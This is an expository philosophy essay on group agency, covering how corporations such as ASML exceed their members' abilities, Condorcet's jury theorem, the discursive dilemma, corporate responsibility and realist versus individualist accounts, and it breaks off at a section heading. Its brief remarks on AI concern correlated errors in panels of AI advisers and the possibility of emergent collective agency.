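# Group agency and how collectives more capable than their members are constrained

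## What a group agent is and how it comes to exceed its members

A group agent is an organised collective that forms something like beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. Firms, courts, churches, universities and states are the usual examples. Such bodies can find out, decide and bring about things that none of their members can, yet they owe those members a good deal. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked how a collective gains powers its members lack, and what makes it use those powers as it should.

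The Dutch company ASML shows how far a group's abilities can exceed those of its members. It builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuitry on advanced computer chips, and it has no commercial rival in that technology, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. Its newest model costs about 400 million US dollars. The German optics maker ZEISS supplies the mirror system of an EUV machine, which has over 35,000 parts according to the market-research firm TrendForce. Jacobs reports in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that assembly takes months and that a single missing component can stall it. An ASML supply-chain manager told the logistics company DHL that ASML handles around 6,000 engineering changes every year. ASML employs more than 44,500 people, according to its *High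 NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). None of them could build the machine alone, and very probably none of them understands all of it.

### The conditions of agency

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The entity must have representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are; motivational states, which encode its goals, or how it would like things to be; and a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs. For example, List believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions do not require a brain or an inner life, so a dog, a robot and a company may all meet them.

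ASML meets these conditions fairly easily. Its order books and test records represent what customers want and how the machines perform. It has a target of at least 60 EUV systems this year, and it trains engineers and enlarges its cleanrooms to reach it.

A street full of pedestrians is not a group agent. Attributing a collective belief or goal to them would explain nothing about their movements that their separate errands don't already explain. A strike is a harder case, because strikers share an aim and coordinate their actions. List still places the agency in the individual workers, who jointly produce an effect without forming a further agent. The union behind the strike is a stronger candidate for group agency, since it has officers, rules and purposes that outlast the dispute.

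The strikers lack standing procedures for deciding what to do next. A group needs such procedures, like those of a lifeboat service, to be an agent, because an agent has to pursue its goals across varied circumstances. Philip Pettit, List's co-author on the theory of group agency, gives an example of a group without them in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). Strangers on a beach see a child drowning and rescue the child by forming a human chain into the water. Nothing in the way the group is organised determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what such helpful individuals would have worked out.

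A group can remain an agent even if its members disagree bitterly or joined reluctantly. Bees serve the hive more or less automatically, but on Pettit's account people have to go along with a group knowingly. He allows that a worker may do so because the alternative is starvation, so membership does not prove that the member had any power to bargain over its terms.

List takes the usefulness of such descriptions in social science as a provisional reason to think that some groups really are agents, though other philosophers dispute the inference. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers makes a bolder claim in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He describes corporations as artificial creatures that already live alongside humans and compete under something like natural selection, which leaves the survivors with a drive to survive.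 His best evidence is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if the company and Jobs had been the same agent. This shows only that Apple was distinct from Jobs, not that it was distinct from the managers who prevailed over him, and Kuipers grants that one could describe the episode as office politics. He also grants that a tiny corporation is indistinguishable from the people who created it, and he denies that a corporation of any size is a person or, in any meaningful sense, conscious.

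### Where the extra capacity comes from

Division of labour accounts for most of what ASML can do. Each specialist masters one part of the work, and procedures join the parts. Kuipers observes that a corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases, reports and memos but most of it in the minds and skills of its people, so the firm can draw on far more than anyone in it could learn. Labour is also divided between firms, since ASML could not make its machine without ZEISS.

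Groups also pool resources. ASML expects to spend about 2.2 billion dollars this year on property, equipment and infrastructure, which none of its engineers could do alone. Part of the explanation is legal. Pettit points out that a group with an authorised voice can make commitments, and others can take it to court if it breaks them. Lenders and customers will therefore deal with it on a larger scale than they would with the same people if they were not organised as a group.

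A corporation also has the advantage of having no fixed lifespan. Kuipers calls it "potentially immortal" and stresses that this lets it accumulate wealth. Money that earns 5% a year grows sevenfold in 40 years, about the length of a working life, and more than 130-fold in a century. Skills and records accumulate in the same way if someone passes them on.

Pooled judgment is the easiest case to analyze exactly. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the members err independently. Then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

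If three members vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, or when exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 64.8%. For a group of n members, the calculation sums C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2, where p is each member's probability of being right and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. The majority is right 75.3% of the time with 11 members and 97.9% of the time with 101. Accuracy rises because the share of correct votes tends to be closer to 60%, which is a majority, in larger groups.

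### When the members err together

Real members do not err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the theorem's independence assumption "notoriously violated". Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a lying witness who fools one juror will probably fool others. Colleagues learn from the same textbooks. A secret ballot does not help much. It stops one vote from influencing another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it leaves the votes' common causes in place.

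A model from the 1980s can be used to calculate the damage. Each member copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on private judgment, which is correct with probability p. The leader's judgment is also correct with probability p. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that each member votes correctly with probability p + π(1 − p) when the leader is right and p(1 − π) when the leader is wrong. Every member is still right with probability p overall, and the correlation between any two votes is π². With p = 0.6 and π = 0.3, members are right 72% of the time when the leader is right and 42% of the time when the leader is wrong, although the correlation is only 0.09. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

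| Members | Independent votes | Correlated votes, overall | Correlated votes, leader right | Correlated votes, leader wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 94.2% | 29.2% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 62.1% | over 99.9% | 5.2% |

The correlated group does worse with 101 members than with 11, because a small group sometimes overrules a mistaken leader by luck and a large one hardly ever does. As the group grows without limit, its reliability falls back to 60%, the same as the leader's alone. To avoid this, members must be right more than half the time even when the leader is wrong, which at p = 0.6 requires π below one sixth. Karge's general condition gives the same threshold, which is equivalent to a correlation below 1/36, or less than 3%.

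Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude, more mildly, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Their result assumes that shared circumstances that push members' accuracy down to, say, 42% are no more common than those that lift it to 58%. The group in the table violates that assumption, which is why its reliability can fall as it grows. Even where the assumption holds, a huge group can do no better than the evidence its members share. The same limit applies to panels of AI advisers, which Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe as rarely independent. Copies of one AI model are the main concern, because a proof in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) implies that a committee's advantage over a single member disappears as the correlation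 between members' errors approaches one.

### Slower and more foolish

Unequal ability can harm a group in another way, by making it less accurate than its best member. If an expert who is right 80% of the time sits on a panel with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, and all three judge independently, the majority is right 74.4% of the time. The panel would do better to leave the decision to the expert. If the colleagues are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than the expert alone. Weaker members lower the average accuracy but also allow errors to cancel, and we have to calculate which effect is larger in each case.

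When members do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 members is right about 2% of the time. We can't assume that members are right more than half the time, and *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the stronger claim that, before any evidence is considered, the theorem's conclusion is highly unlikely to hold for independent voters unless better judges receive more weight. Groups that vote on several linked questions also risk reaching majority decisions that contradict one another.

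Procedure also takes time. Kuipers notes that in a corporation, others usually check one person's decision against the company's goals before anyone acts. This catches errors, but a competent individual could often have finished sooner. He adds that corporations lack imagination, the ability to envision what does not yet exist, and gives Jobs's feeling for future products as an example of what a committee cannot supply. This seems overstated, since a company can employ people with imagination and act on their ideas, as Apple did with Jobs until it fired him. A fairer criticism is that an organisation may fail to recognise which of its members to listen to.

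### Obligation and check

People who call a powerful collective "constrained" may mean that it has obligations or that it is subject to checks. An obligation is what the group owes its members, whether or not anything makes it comply. A check is an arrangement that penalizes or prevents breaking an obligation. A company that has promised its staff a pension still owes it after moving its assets beyond the reach of any court, but the check is gone because no court can make the company pay.

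Checks also vary in strength. Kuipers complains that some corporations treat legal penalties as part of the cost of doing business, and this can be profitable when penalties are low. A fine of one million dollars does not deter a breach worth ten million, and neither does a one-in-ten chance of a fine of ten million. Much of what people owe one another is not required by law, and social pressure enforces it through shame and guilt. If Kuipers is right that a corporation can feel neither, social pressure has to work on the people inside it or on its revenue.

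The sources of a group's capacity also weaken the checks on it. A large firm can outlast and outspend an employee who sues it, and it can lobby to change the law under which she sues. Yet firms and states keep many of their obligations to people far weaker than themselves, including their own members, and it is not obvious why.

List draws a parallel between group agents and AI systems, both of which are non-human agents that can make high-stakes decisions. In a society of AI systems, many AI agents of differing ability would interact with one another and with people under shared rules. The parallel raises the question of whether the arrangements that hold a firm or a state to its obligations would also restrain the strongest members of such a society.

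## The view that some groups are agents in their own right

Realists about group agency hold that a firm is distinct from its current managers and shareholders, as it must be to owe its staff a pension. On their view, a group's beliefs and goals can differ from those of its members, and statements about what a company wants or a court thinks can be literally true.

The American philosopher Peter French gave the view its modern form in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He drew attention to what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which has two parts. An organisation chart sets out who answers to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules, mostly part of company policy, determines which decisions count as the corporation's. If a depot manager buys a van within her spending limit and for a purpose that company policy allows, the company has bought a van. But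 if she uses the company's money to buy her son a car, that is theft by her and not a purchase by the company. French's own example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who voted to join may each have had private motives, but if the decision went through the proper channels and fitted company policy, Gulf Oil itself joined, and for corporate reasons.

A sceptic can accept that French's structure determines which acts to attribute to a corporation and still deny that the corporation is really an agent. The rules of football determine when a team has won, but we don't conclude from this that the team has a mind. Realists therefore need a further argument for corporate agency.

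### The argument from explanation

The British philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that a sentence about the resolve of the industrial working class was only an indirect way of talking about most industrial workers. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, grants this about the working class, which is too loosely organised to be an agent, but not about firms and states. He argues that social scientists cannot explain what certain collectives do without ascribing agency to them. He also argues that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour scientifically without ascribing a property to it, we have good reason to believe it has that property, though later evidence could defeat that reason. He concludes that we have good reason to believe that those collectives are agents, on much the same grounds as we accept physical forces.

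List's examples come from economics and international relations. The textbook theory of the firm treats a company as an agent that maximises its expected profit given its beliefs about the market. The "realist" school of international relations also treats states as agents, and game-theoretic models of the Cold War often had just two players, the United States and the Soviet Union, each with strategic aims and beliefs about how the other would respond.

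These examples show that treating firms and states as agents is useful. Showing that it is indispensable is much harder, because that means ruling out any equally good explanation of the same behaviour in terms of directors, officials and voters. List assumes that a case can be made for each premise and grants that the models are somewhat simplistic.

The conclusion that some groups are agents is also weaker than it sounds. List accepts that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting his three conditions for agency, because it represents the actual temperature, has a target temperature and acts to close the gap. Nobody thinks a thermostat has duties, so a firm must be much more than an agent in this thin sense if its agency is to affect what it owes its members.

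### The discursive dilemma

The realists' more distinctive argument comes from the logic of voting. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed a problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002) generalised it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it.

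| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but a court that adopted all three majority views would contradict itself. It would hold that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable, although all three judges accept that the law makes him liable if he breached a valid contract. This happens because the majorities consist of different people. Judges 1 and 3 think the contract was valid, judges 2 and 3 think there was a breach, and only judge 3 thinks both.

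The defendant owes nothing if the court votes only on liability, but he has to pay if it votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from the results. The same votes support opposite verdicts, so in a case like this, whoever chooses the procedure determines who wins.

Such cases need not be rare. Each judge can answer the two questions about the contract in four ways, so three judges can give 64 patterns of answers. Six of these produce the clash, so it would occur about 9% of the time if all patterns were equally likely. Under the same assumption, the figure approaches 25% in a very large group, because both premises win majorities about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the members accept both. Real judges do not answer at random, and a court whose members mostly agree will face the problem less often.

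### Why no voting rule removes it

Majority voting is not the only culprit. List and Pettit proved that any procedure that resembles it in a few basic respects has the same defect. Take a group of at least two members who judge two unconnected propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". Each member's judgments are consistent and complete, and include whatever follows from them. The theorem then concerns four conditions that one might want the group's procedure to meet:

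- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of rational judgments that the members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments, so that everyone counts equally.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete (of a proposition and its negation it accepts one), consistent, and deductively closed, which means that the group accepts every proposition on the list that follows from others it accepts.

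No procedure meets all four. Given anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it, so the group must treat two propositions with equal support the same way. Suppose first that the group has an even number of members, half of whom accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

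The court's votes prove the result for three members. Let P be the claim that the contract was valid and Q the claim that there was a breach. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q". Each proposition has two votes, so the group must accept all three or none. It cannot accept all three, because they are inconsistent. If it accepts none, it has not accepted the negation of "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

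The proof extends to any larger odd number n of members. Let (n − 1)/2 members accept both P and Q, one accept P alone, one accept Q alone, and the remaining (n − 3)/2 accept neither. Each of the three propositions then has exactly (n + 1)/2 supporters, and the same contradiction follows. The argument does not assume majority voting, so a group that raises or lowers its voting threshold will still violate one of the conditions.

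### The escape routes

A group that wants coherent views has to give up at least one condition. It can give up universal domain if its members' disagreements have a simple structure. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) identifies one such structure, called unidimensional alignment. Members are aligned in this way if they can stand in a line, for example from political left to right, so that on every proposition those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote, so the majority's judgments match that person's and are consistent. The three judges cannot form such a line, because each is alone against the other two on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion may bring members closer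 to alignment but does not guarantee it.

Some groups can also do without completeness. If the court adopts only those propositions that more than two thirds of its members accept, it will never accept P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" together. Fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. But in a court of three, more than two thirds means all three judges, so the court in the table would have no view about the contract, the breach or liability. A debating society can accept that, but a court has to give the parties a verdict.

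If a group gives up anonymity, it can let one member decide everything. The group's views will then be as coherent as that member's, but they will reflect only that member's judgement. A milder version gives each premise to the members who know most about it. A firm's engineers might judge whether a machine is dangerous and its accountants whether a guard is affordable, and the firm then draws the conclusion from both judgements. Large organisations often do something like this so that not everyone has to judge everything.

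The most interesting option is to give up systematicity, especially by using the premise-based procedure. The group votes only on the premises and deduces the conclusion from the results. Members have an equal say on each premise, and the group's judgments are consistent, but its view about the conclusion no longer depends on what its members think about the conclusion. Pettit calls this step the collectivisation of reason, because the group draws the inference instead of each member drawing it separately. List and Pettit describe many groups that have reasons to want such a procedure, since they are expected to give reasons for their decisions and a vote on the conclusion alone provides none. A promotions committee may have to justify its choice by the candidate's qualifications, experience and likely relations with colleagues. Trustees must follow the terms of a trust, and a party needs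 a programme that it can defend in public.

The judges could also restore consistency by keeping the majority view that the defendant is not liable and giving up a premise instead. Under what List and Pettit call a sequential priority rule, the group takes questions in a fixed order and votes on a question only if its earlier answers have not already settled it. If the court votes on the contract first and liability second, it will hold that the contract was valid and the defendant is not liable. It must then conclude that there was no breach, even though two of its three members believe there was one. If it votes on breach second instead, it must find him liable. The rule guarantees consistency but makes the result depend on the order of the questions.

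A straw vote is more flexible than a procedure that always binds a group to its earlier votes. The members vote provisionally on every question, look for contradictions, and then vote on which revision to make. According to Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit favours this procedure because it lets a group revise its judgments, just as a rational person may well drop one of her beliefs rather than accept an absurd consequence of them.

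### How the group's view comes apart from its members'

A group can reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine a company owned by its three employees, who are considering whether to forgo a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They have agreed that the sacrifice is right if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. One employee doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third cannot bear the loss. Each accepts the other two premises, so every premise has a majority of two to one. If the company uses the premise-based procedure, it will forgo the rise, though all three employees are against doing so.

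The same effect can arise over time in groups that never vote on linked questions together. A political party might decide in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it must decide whether to cut other spending. Unless it is willing to borrow or revise an earlier decision, it has to make the cuts, whatever most of its members now prefer. A party that ignored its earlier decisions at each vote would be a poor planner, just like a person who forgot in June what she had promised in January. The pressure to stay consistent with its past decisions moves the party's views away from what regular polls of its members would show.

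Realists infer that we cannot tell what a group thinks about a question just from what its members think about that question. List and Pettit accept that the group's attitudes could not change unless something about the members changed. But those attitudes depend on the whole pattern of members' judgments and the procedure that combines them, and the group then acts on its own view. An outsider who wants to predict whether the company will install the guard would do better to ask for its policy than to poll the staff on the pay rise. An individualist will answer that the members' votes and the rule for combining them still explain the whole outcome.

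### Responsibility

The practical importance of group agency is clearest when an organisation does serious harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank while sailing from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operator, Townsend Thoresen, was sloppy about safety at every level. Yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster, and the company's failings as an organisation counted for little because the law focused on individual guilt. Pettit and List use the case to illustrate a responsibility gap, in which a group causes harm but the blame its members deserve adds up to less than seems appropriate.

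List does not infer from the gap that the company must have been responsible, because some harms are nobody's fault. If pedestrians converge in a way nobody could have foreseen and cause a stampede, and neither they nor the police did anything wrong, it would be silly to look for a culprit. A company is different only if it can be responsible, and List sets three conditions for this. It must be a moral agent, able to judge its choices right or wrong and be guided by those judgments. It must have reasonable access to the information it needs for those judgments. And it must have enough freedom and control to choose.

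A well-organised company can meet all three conditions. It can find out how its operations will affect other people at least as well as a private person can. It has a choice if its board could have taken the safer course. It is a moral agent if it has procedures for raising ethical objections and acting on them. Whether it has these depends on its design, and a company could be very good at making profits without having any. List therefore suggests that powerful group agents should have to show that they are fit to be held responsible before they receive a charter or a licence. A ferry company that could not show this would not be allowed to run ferries. Fines and limits on what a company may do would be the corporate equivalents of the penalties courts impose on people.

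List argues that no general scheme will pass all of a group's responsibility down to its members. If members are responsible only for the difference their votes made, nobody is responsible for a decision carried by ten votes, since no single change of vote would have altered it. If they are responsible only for outcomes they voted for, nobody is responsible for the pay sacrifice, which the employees opposed. A subtler test counts a contribution if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Under this test, the voters in the ten-vote majority are responsible, and presumably so are the employees, since each of them supplied votes on the premises. The responsibility left over may therefore be smaller than List's argument suggests. He agrees that managers who carry out a decision, directors and owners who authorise it, and founders who design the organisation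 may all be personally to blame, but he claims that their blame need not add up to all of the group's responsibility.

### Rights and control

List argues that someone who thinks companies can have duties in their own right need not endorse *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, in which the US Supreme Court extended certain free-speech rights to corporations. He distinguishes rights that an agent has because it matters in itself from rights that it has because the arrangement serves someone else, as a doctor's professional rights serve the public. Firms and universities need rights to own property, employ staff, make contracts and go to court, but these are all of the second kind. We are entitled to withdraw these rights if they stop serving people, or perhaps animals. It also seems to follow that a government that dissolves a company may wrong its workers and creditors but does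 not wrong the company.

The weak point in List's argument is the claim that groups do not matter in themselves. He bases it on consciousness, arguing that only something with subjective experiences, or the potential for them, can matter in itself, and that corporations have no such experiences. He cites neuroscientific theories that link consciousness to massive, high-bandwidth feedback of the kind found in the human cortex, which organisations lack. He cannot base the claim on agency, because on his own account firms may be moral agents and great apes are not, yet apes plausibly matter in themselves and firms do not. He also rejects membership of the human species as the basis, because it would exclude all other animals.

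The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, by contrast, has argued that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true. List's reply relies on disputed theories of consciousness, and he makes his conclusion conditional on them. Even if he is right about consciousness, the claim that corporate rights rest on human interests does not establish how far those rights extend. If people were better off when companies had sweeping rights of speech, the argument would support sweeping rights. List considers that claim about *Citizens United* contentious at the least, but it is an empirical question that his theory of agency does not settle.

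Finally, a group that can reach decisions its members reject can also turn against them, so List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) treats members' control as a requirement of good design, alongside sound judgment and the right incentives. The two demands of the dilemma conflict here, because the more tightly a group binds itself to consistency, the less each member's opinion on a given question determines what it does. The employees in the example controlled every premise and still got a result that none of them wanted. They would keep more control if they could see the result before it took effect and reopen a premise, as a straw vote allows. They would also keep more if the company's rules required the consent of those affected for certain matters, such as a cut in anyone's pay. Realism by itself guarantees neither safeguard, since an organisation can be a perfectly coherent agent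 and still give most of its members no say.

### Can a group make itself an agent?

Pettit holds that group agents are made, not born. Townsend objects that it is hard to see who makes them. If the group makes itself, it must already be an agent, so there is nothing left to make. If the members make it, they must together do something that Townsend thinks only the group could do.

He begins with the dilemma itself, using the example of a television station that asks three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of one of two regular programmes. Two want the diving, but two oppose dropping the first programme and two oppose dropping the second. Taken together, these answers are as inconsistent as the court's, but nobody would call the viewers irrational for disagreeing. Inconsistency seems to be a fault only in something that is already a single agent, so it can't explain why a collection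 of people should become one.

Pettit can answer that the judges, unlike the viewers, have a common purpose. If the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, they would have to fill the evening schedule, and so would have to resolve the contradiction. To have such a purpose, they need only what philosophers call a joint intention, which consists of attitudes held by individuals. Each person intends that they achieve the goal together and intends to do his or her part, because each believes that the others intend the same. All of this is common knowledge among them. Townsend accepts that this explains the pressure to be consistent without assuming a group agent.

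Townsend is less satisfied with Pettit's account of how members respond to the pressure. Pettit thinks that they act jointly to set common goals, adopt procedures for forming judgments, and appoint people to act on them. Townsend doubts that anyone can intend to play a part in this, because to collectivise reason is to stop acting as an independent agent and become a component of another one. He compares it to wanting to discover *by accident* that one's partner is having an affair. Someone might hope for such a discovery but cannot intend it, because anything they did to bring it about would mean it was no longer an accident. He adds that when the straw vote works, the group is reasoning about its own views, so the vote presupposes the agent that it was supposed to create.

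I think the comparison fails. A judge who intends to sign the court's ruling even when she is outvoted is binding her future conduct, as people do when they agree to abide by a referee's decision. That intention doesn't defeat her purpose. The worry about straw votes is stronger, but it can be answered by looking at the order of events. People found a club at a meeting that is not yet a meeting of the club. Similarly, several people can agree, as individuals, on a rule for settling contradictions and first apply it as individuals. They become a group agent only as the practice becomes established and they come to rely on it. This can happen gradually, with no exact moment at which the group begins to exist, just as a child can gradually become responsible for what it does.

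Drawing on Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel, Townsend proposes that a group's standing as an agent depends partly on whether other people recognise it as one. This proposal is worth keeping even if his objection fails. It fits the way companies come into being, since a firm needs a registrar to record it, banks to deal with it and courts to enforce its contracts. If a group owes some of its agency to recognition by outsiders, they can attach conditions to that recognition, as List's licensing scheme would.

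### A causal test

All these arguments leave vague how much unity a group needs to count as an agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test that one could in principle run. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of the systems has, but the test applies equally to groups of people.

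One test of whether a group is a single agent compares two models of it. The detailed model contains every member and describes how each responds to the rest. The simple model replaces the members with one agent that chooses whatever best serves a single utility function, a formula that assigns a score to each outcome. Researchers then need a way to translate a change imposed on the members, such as a tax on some of them, into a change in the single agent. The group counts as one agent if imposing the change on the members leads the group to the same result, or the same probabilities of results, as translating the change first and working out what the single agent would do.

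Interventions matter because it is too easy to fit a utility function to past behaviour. Anything can be described as maximising a function that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, no non-trivial agent can emerge from parts that never adjust to anything. Their example of a non-trivial agent that does emerge is actor-critic, a common machine-learning design in which one component (the critic) tries to predict rewards accurately and the other (the actor) chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither component aims at the reward itself, but the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that does.

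Their simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ from person to person. Citizens get some benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and are harmed by the total. The researchers lowered various citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the Nash equilibrium, the outcome at which no citizen could do better by voting differently. They then trained a neural network to predict each country's pollution as if the country were one agent with a utility function of the same form. The baseline predicts that pollution stays at its pre-intervention level.

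They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report how much they value each outcome, the rule picks the outcome with the highest total value, and each citizen pays for the loss their report imposes on the others. Median voting picks the middle proposal. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides alone.

| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
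|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% (worse) |

How a group makes decisions therefore affects how far it behaves like a single agent, even when the citizens are similar people with similar preferences. French, List and Pettit would expect this, and under the test, behaving like a single agent is a matter of degree.

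However, the best result, under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, is less impressive than it looks. The rule maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and a sum of formulas of the form aq − bq² − dQ² has the same form. The country is therefore an agent of the kind the method assumes, and the method only had to find the coefficients. Median voting is a fairer test, because nothing guarantees in advance that the median vote will behave like a fixed utility function. The random dictator's failure is also ambiguous, since no model can predict the outcome of a lottery, and the baseline does badly there too.

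The simulation is meant as a proof of concept and favors simplicity over realism. It has no parties, officials or history, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on an actual government or firm. It also does not establish List's premise that group agency is indispensable, because the citizen-level model generated the data. The description in terms of individuals is therefore complete and correct in this case, and the country-level model is a convenient approximation. The country-level model would be worth using where the individual details were unknown or took too much computation, as is usually the case with real states.

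Passing the test would not show that a group can tell right from wrong or that it answers to its members. Suppose the same citizen always set a country's pollution level. Her utility function has exactly the form the simple model assumes, so the country would pass perfectly even though its other citizens had no control over it.

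## The view that only the members act

Individualists about group agency think that whatever a group does, particular people do it. In a country where one citizen decides everything, for example, changing a policy would require persuading or replacing that citizen. Individualists agree that firms sign contracts and that states go to war. But they claim that we have described such events completely once we know which people did what and under which rules, so we need no further agent to explain them.

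Quinton held that talk about a group is an indirect way of talking about most of its members, but this doesn't work for a firm. When a company files for bankruptcy, most of its employees and shareholders take no part in the filing. Later individualists have therefore tried to explain how an act by a few people can count as the act of the whole group.

### How a few people can act for the rest

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig bases his explanation on proxies. A proxy is someone whose act counts, in the right conditions, as the act of another person or a group. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) gives the example of a company that files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. A person can also have a proxy, such as a friend with power of attorney who signs the documents to sell that person's house.

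Proxies depend on rules that make an activity possible, as the rules of chess do. Other rules, such as those in *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual of parliamentary procedure, regulate an activity that could exist without them. The rules of chess specify what a king can do but not which object is the king, so the players have to agree on one. Ludwig uses the term "status function" for a function that something has only because the parties accept it. Twenty-dollar bills have status functions, and so do judges and company spokespeople, who must also accept the role themselves and use their own judgement in it.

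Suppose the members of a club unanimously choose a spokesperson and give her a message for the press. When she reads it out, the club has announced something, because the members authorised her and the message, and because the journalists know she is speaking for the club. These are all facts about what individuals do and accept. Ludwig adds that every member is an agent of the announcement. Their authorisation helped cause it and is also part of what makes her speech the club's announcement, just as each person in a ring around a house is part of what makes the house surrounded.

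Officials in large organisations usually have more freedom than this. In another of Ludwig's examples, a club leaves its president to hire office staff, and she hires John Smith and Mary Jones. The club has then hired them, but its members did not intend to hire those two people and may not know that she has. Officials can also appoint further officials, as managers do. The members then have little direct part in most of what the organisation does, but on Ludwig's view they are still agents of it, because every later appointment rests on an authorisation in which they took part. The same reasoning applies to the three employees who went without a pay rise they all wanted because of their voting procedure. They authorised the procedure and so are agents of its result, though none of them intended it.

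One difficulty is that most members of an old organisation joined long after others had set it up. Ludwig replies that people who join accept the existing roles and so help to authorise them, even if they don't know what the roles are, much as people accept contracts without reading the fine print. His fallback is that even if some members contribute nothing to what a group does, it doesn't follow that the group is an agent over and above its members. The fallback seems sound, but the comparison with contracts depends on newcomers having been able to refuse, and Ludwig leaves coerced membership to his longer works.

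Ludwig discusses people who never authorised those with power over them. Captors give prisoners of war a role and enforce its rules by threats, whether or not the prisoners accept it. A court-appointed guardian who sells a child's property acts in the child's name, but we don't say the child has sold it. Ludwig denies that the guardian is the child's proxy. By the same test, a dictator's acts are not the acts of subjects who never accepted his rule, even if he acts in their name.

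### Plans that fit together

On Ludwig's account, people who follow the rules of a club or a company share an intention to do so. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, explains shared intentions entirely in terms of individuals' plans. Suppose Alice and Bill intend to paint a house together. Each intends that they paint it, and each will keep that intention only as long as the other does. They are committed to making their detailed plans fit together, they adjust to each other as they work, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their detailed plans need not be the same. If Alice wants cheap paint and Bill wants to use a particular shop, they can buy that shop's cheapest paint. But if Alice wants red, Bill wants blue, and neither will compromise, they are not cooperating in Bratman's sense, even if the house gets painted.

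Realists accept this account of small, temporary groups, such as the rescuers on the beach. They and individualists disagree about whether a company is just a larger and more complicated case of the same thing. It can't be exactly the same, because most of ASML's employees have never met and could not adjust their plans to one another's. An individualist can answer that roles provide much of the coordination. An engineer fits her plans to her job description and to a few colleagues' plans, and the people who wrote the job descriptions have tried to make the jobs fit together.

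### Two people on a walk

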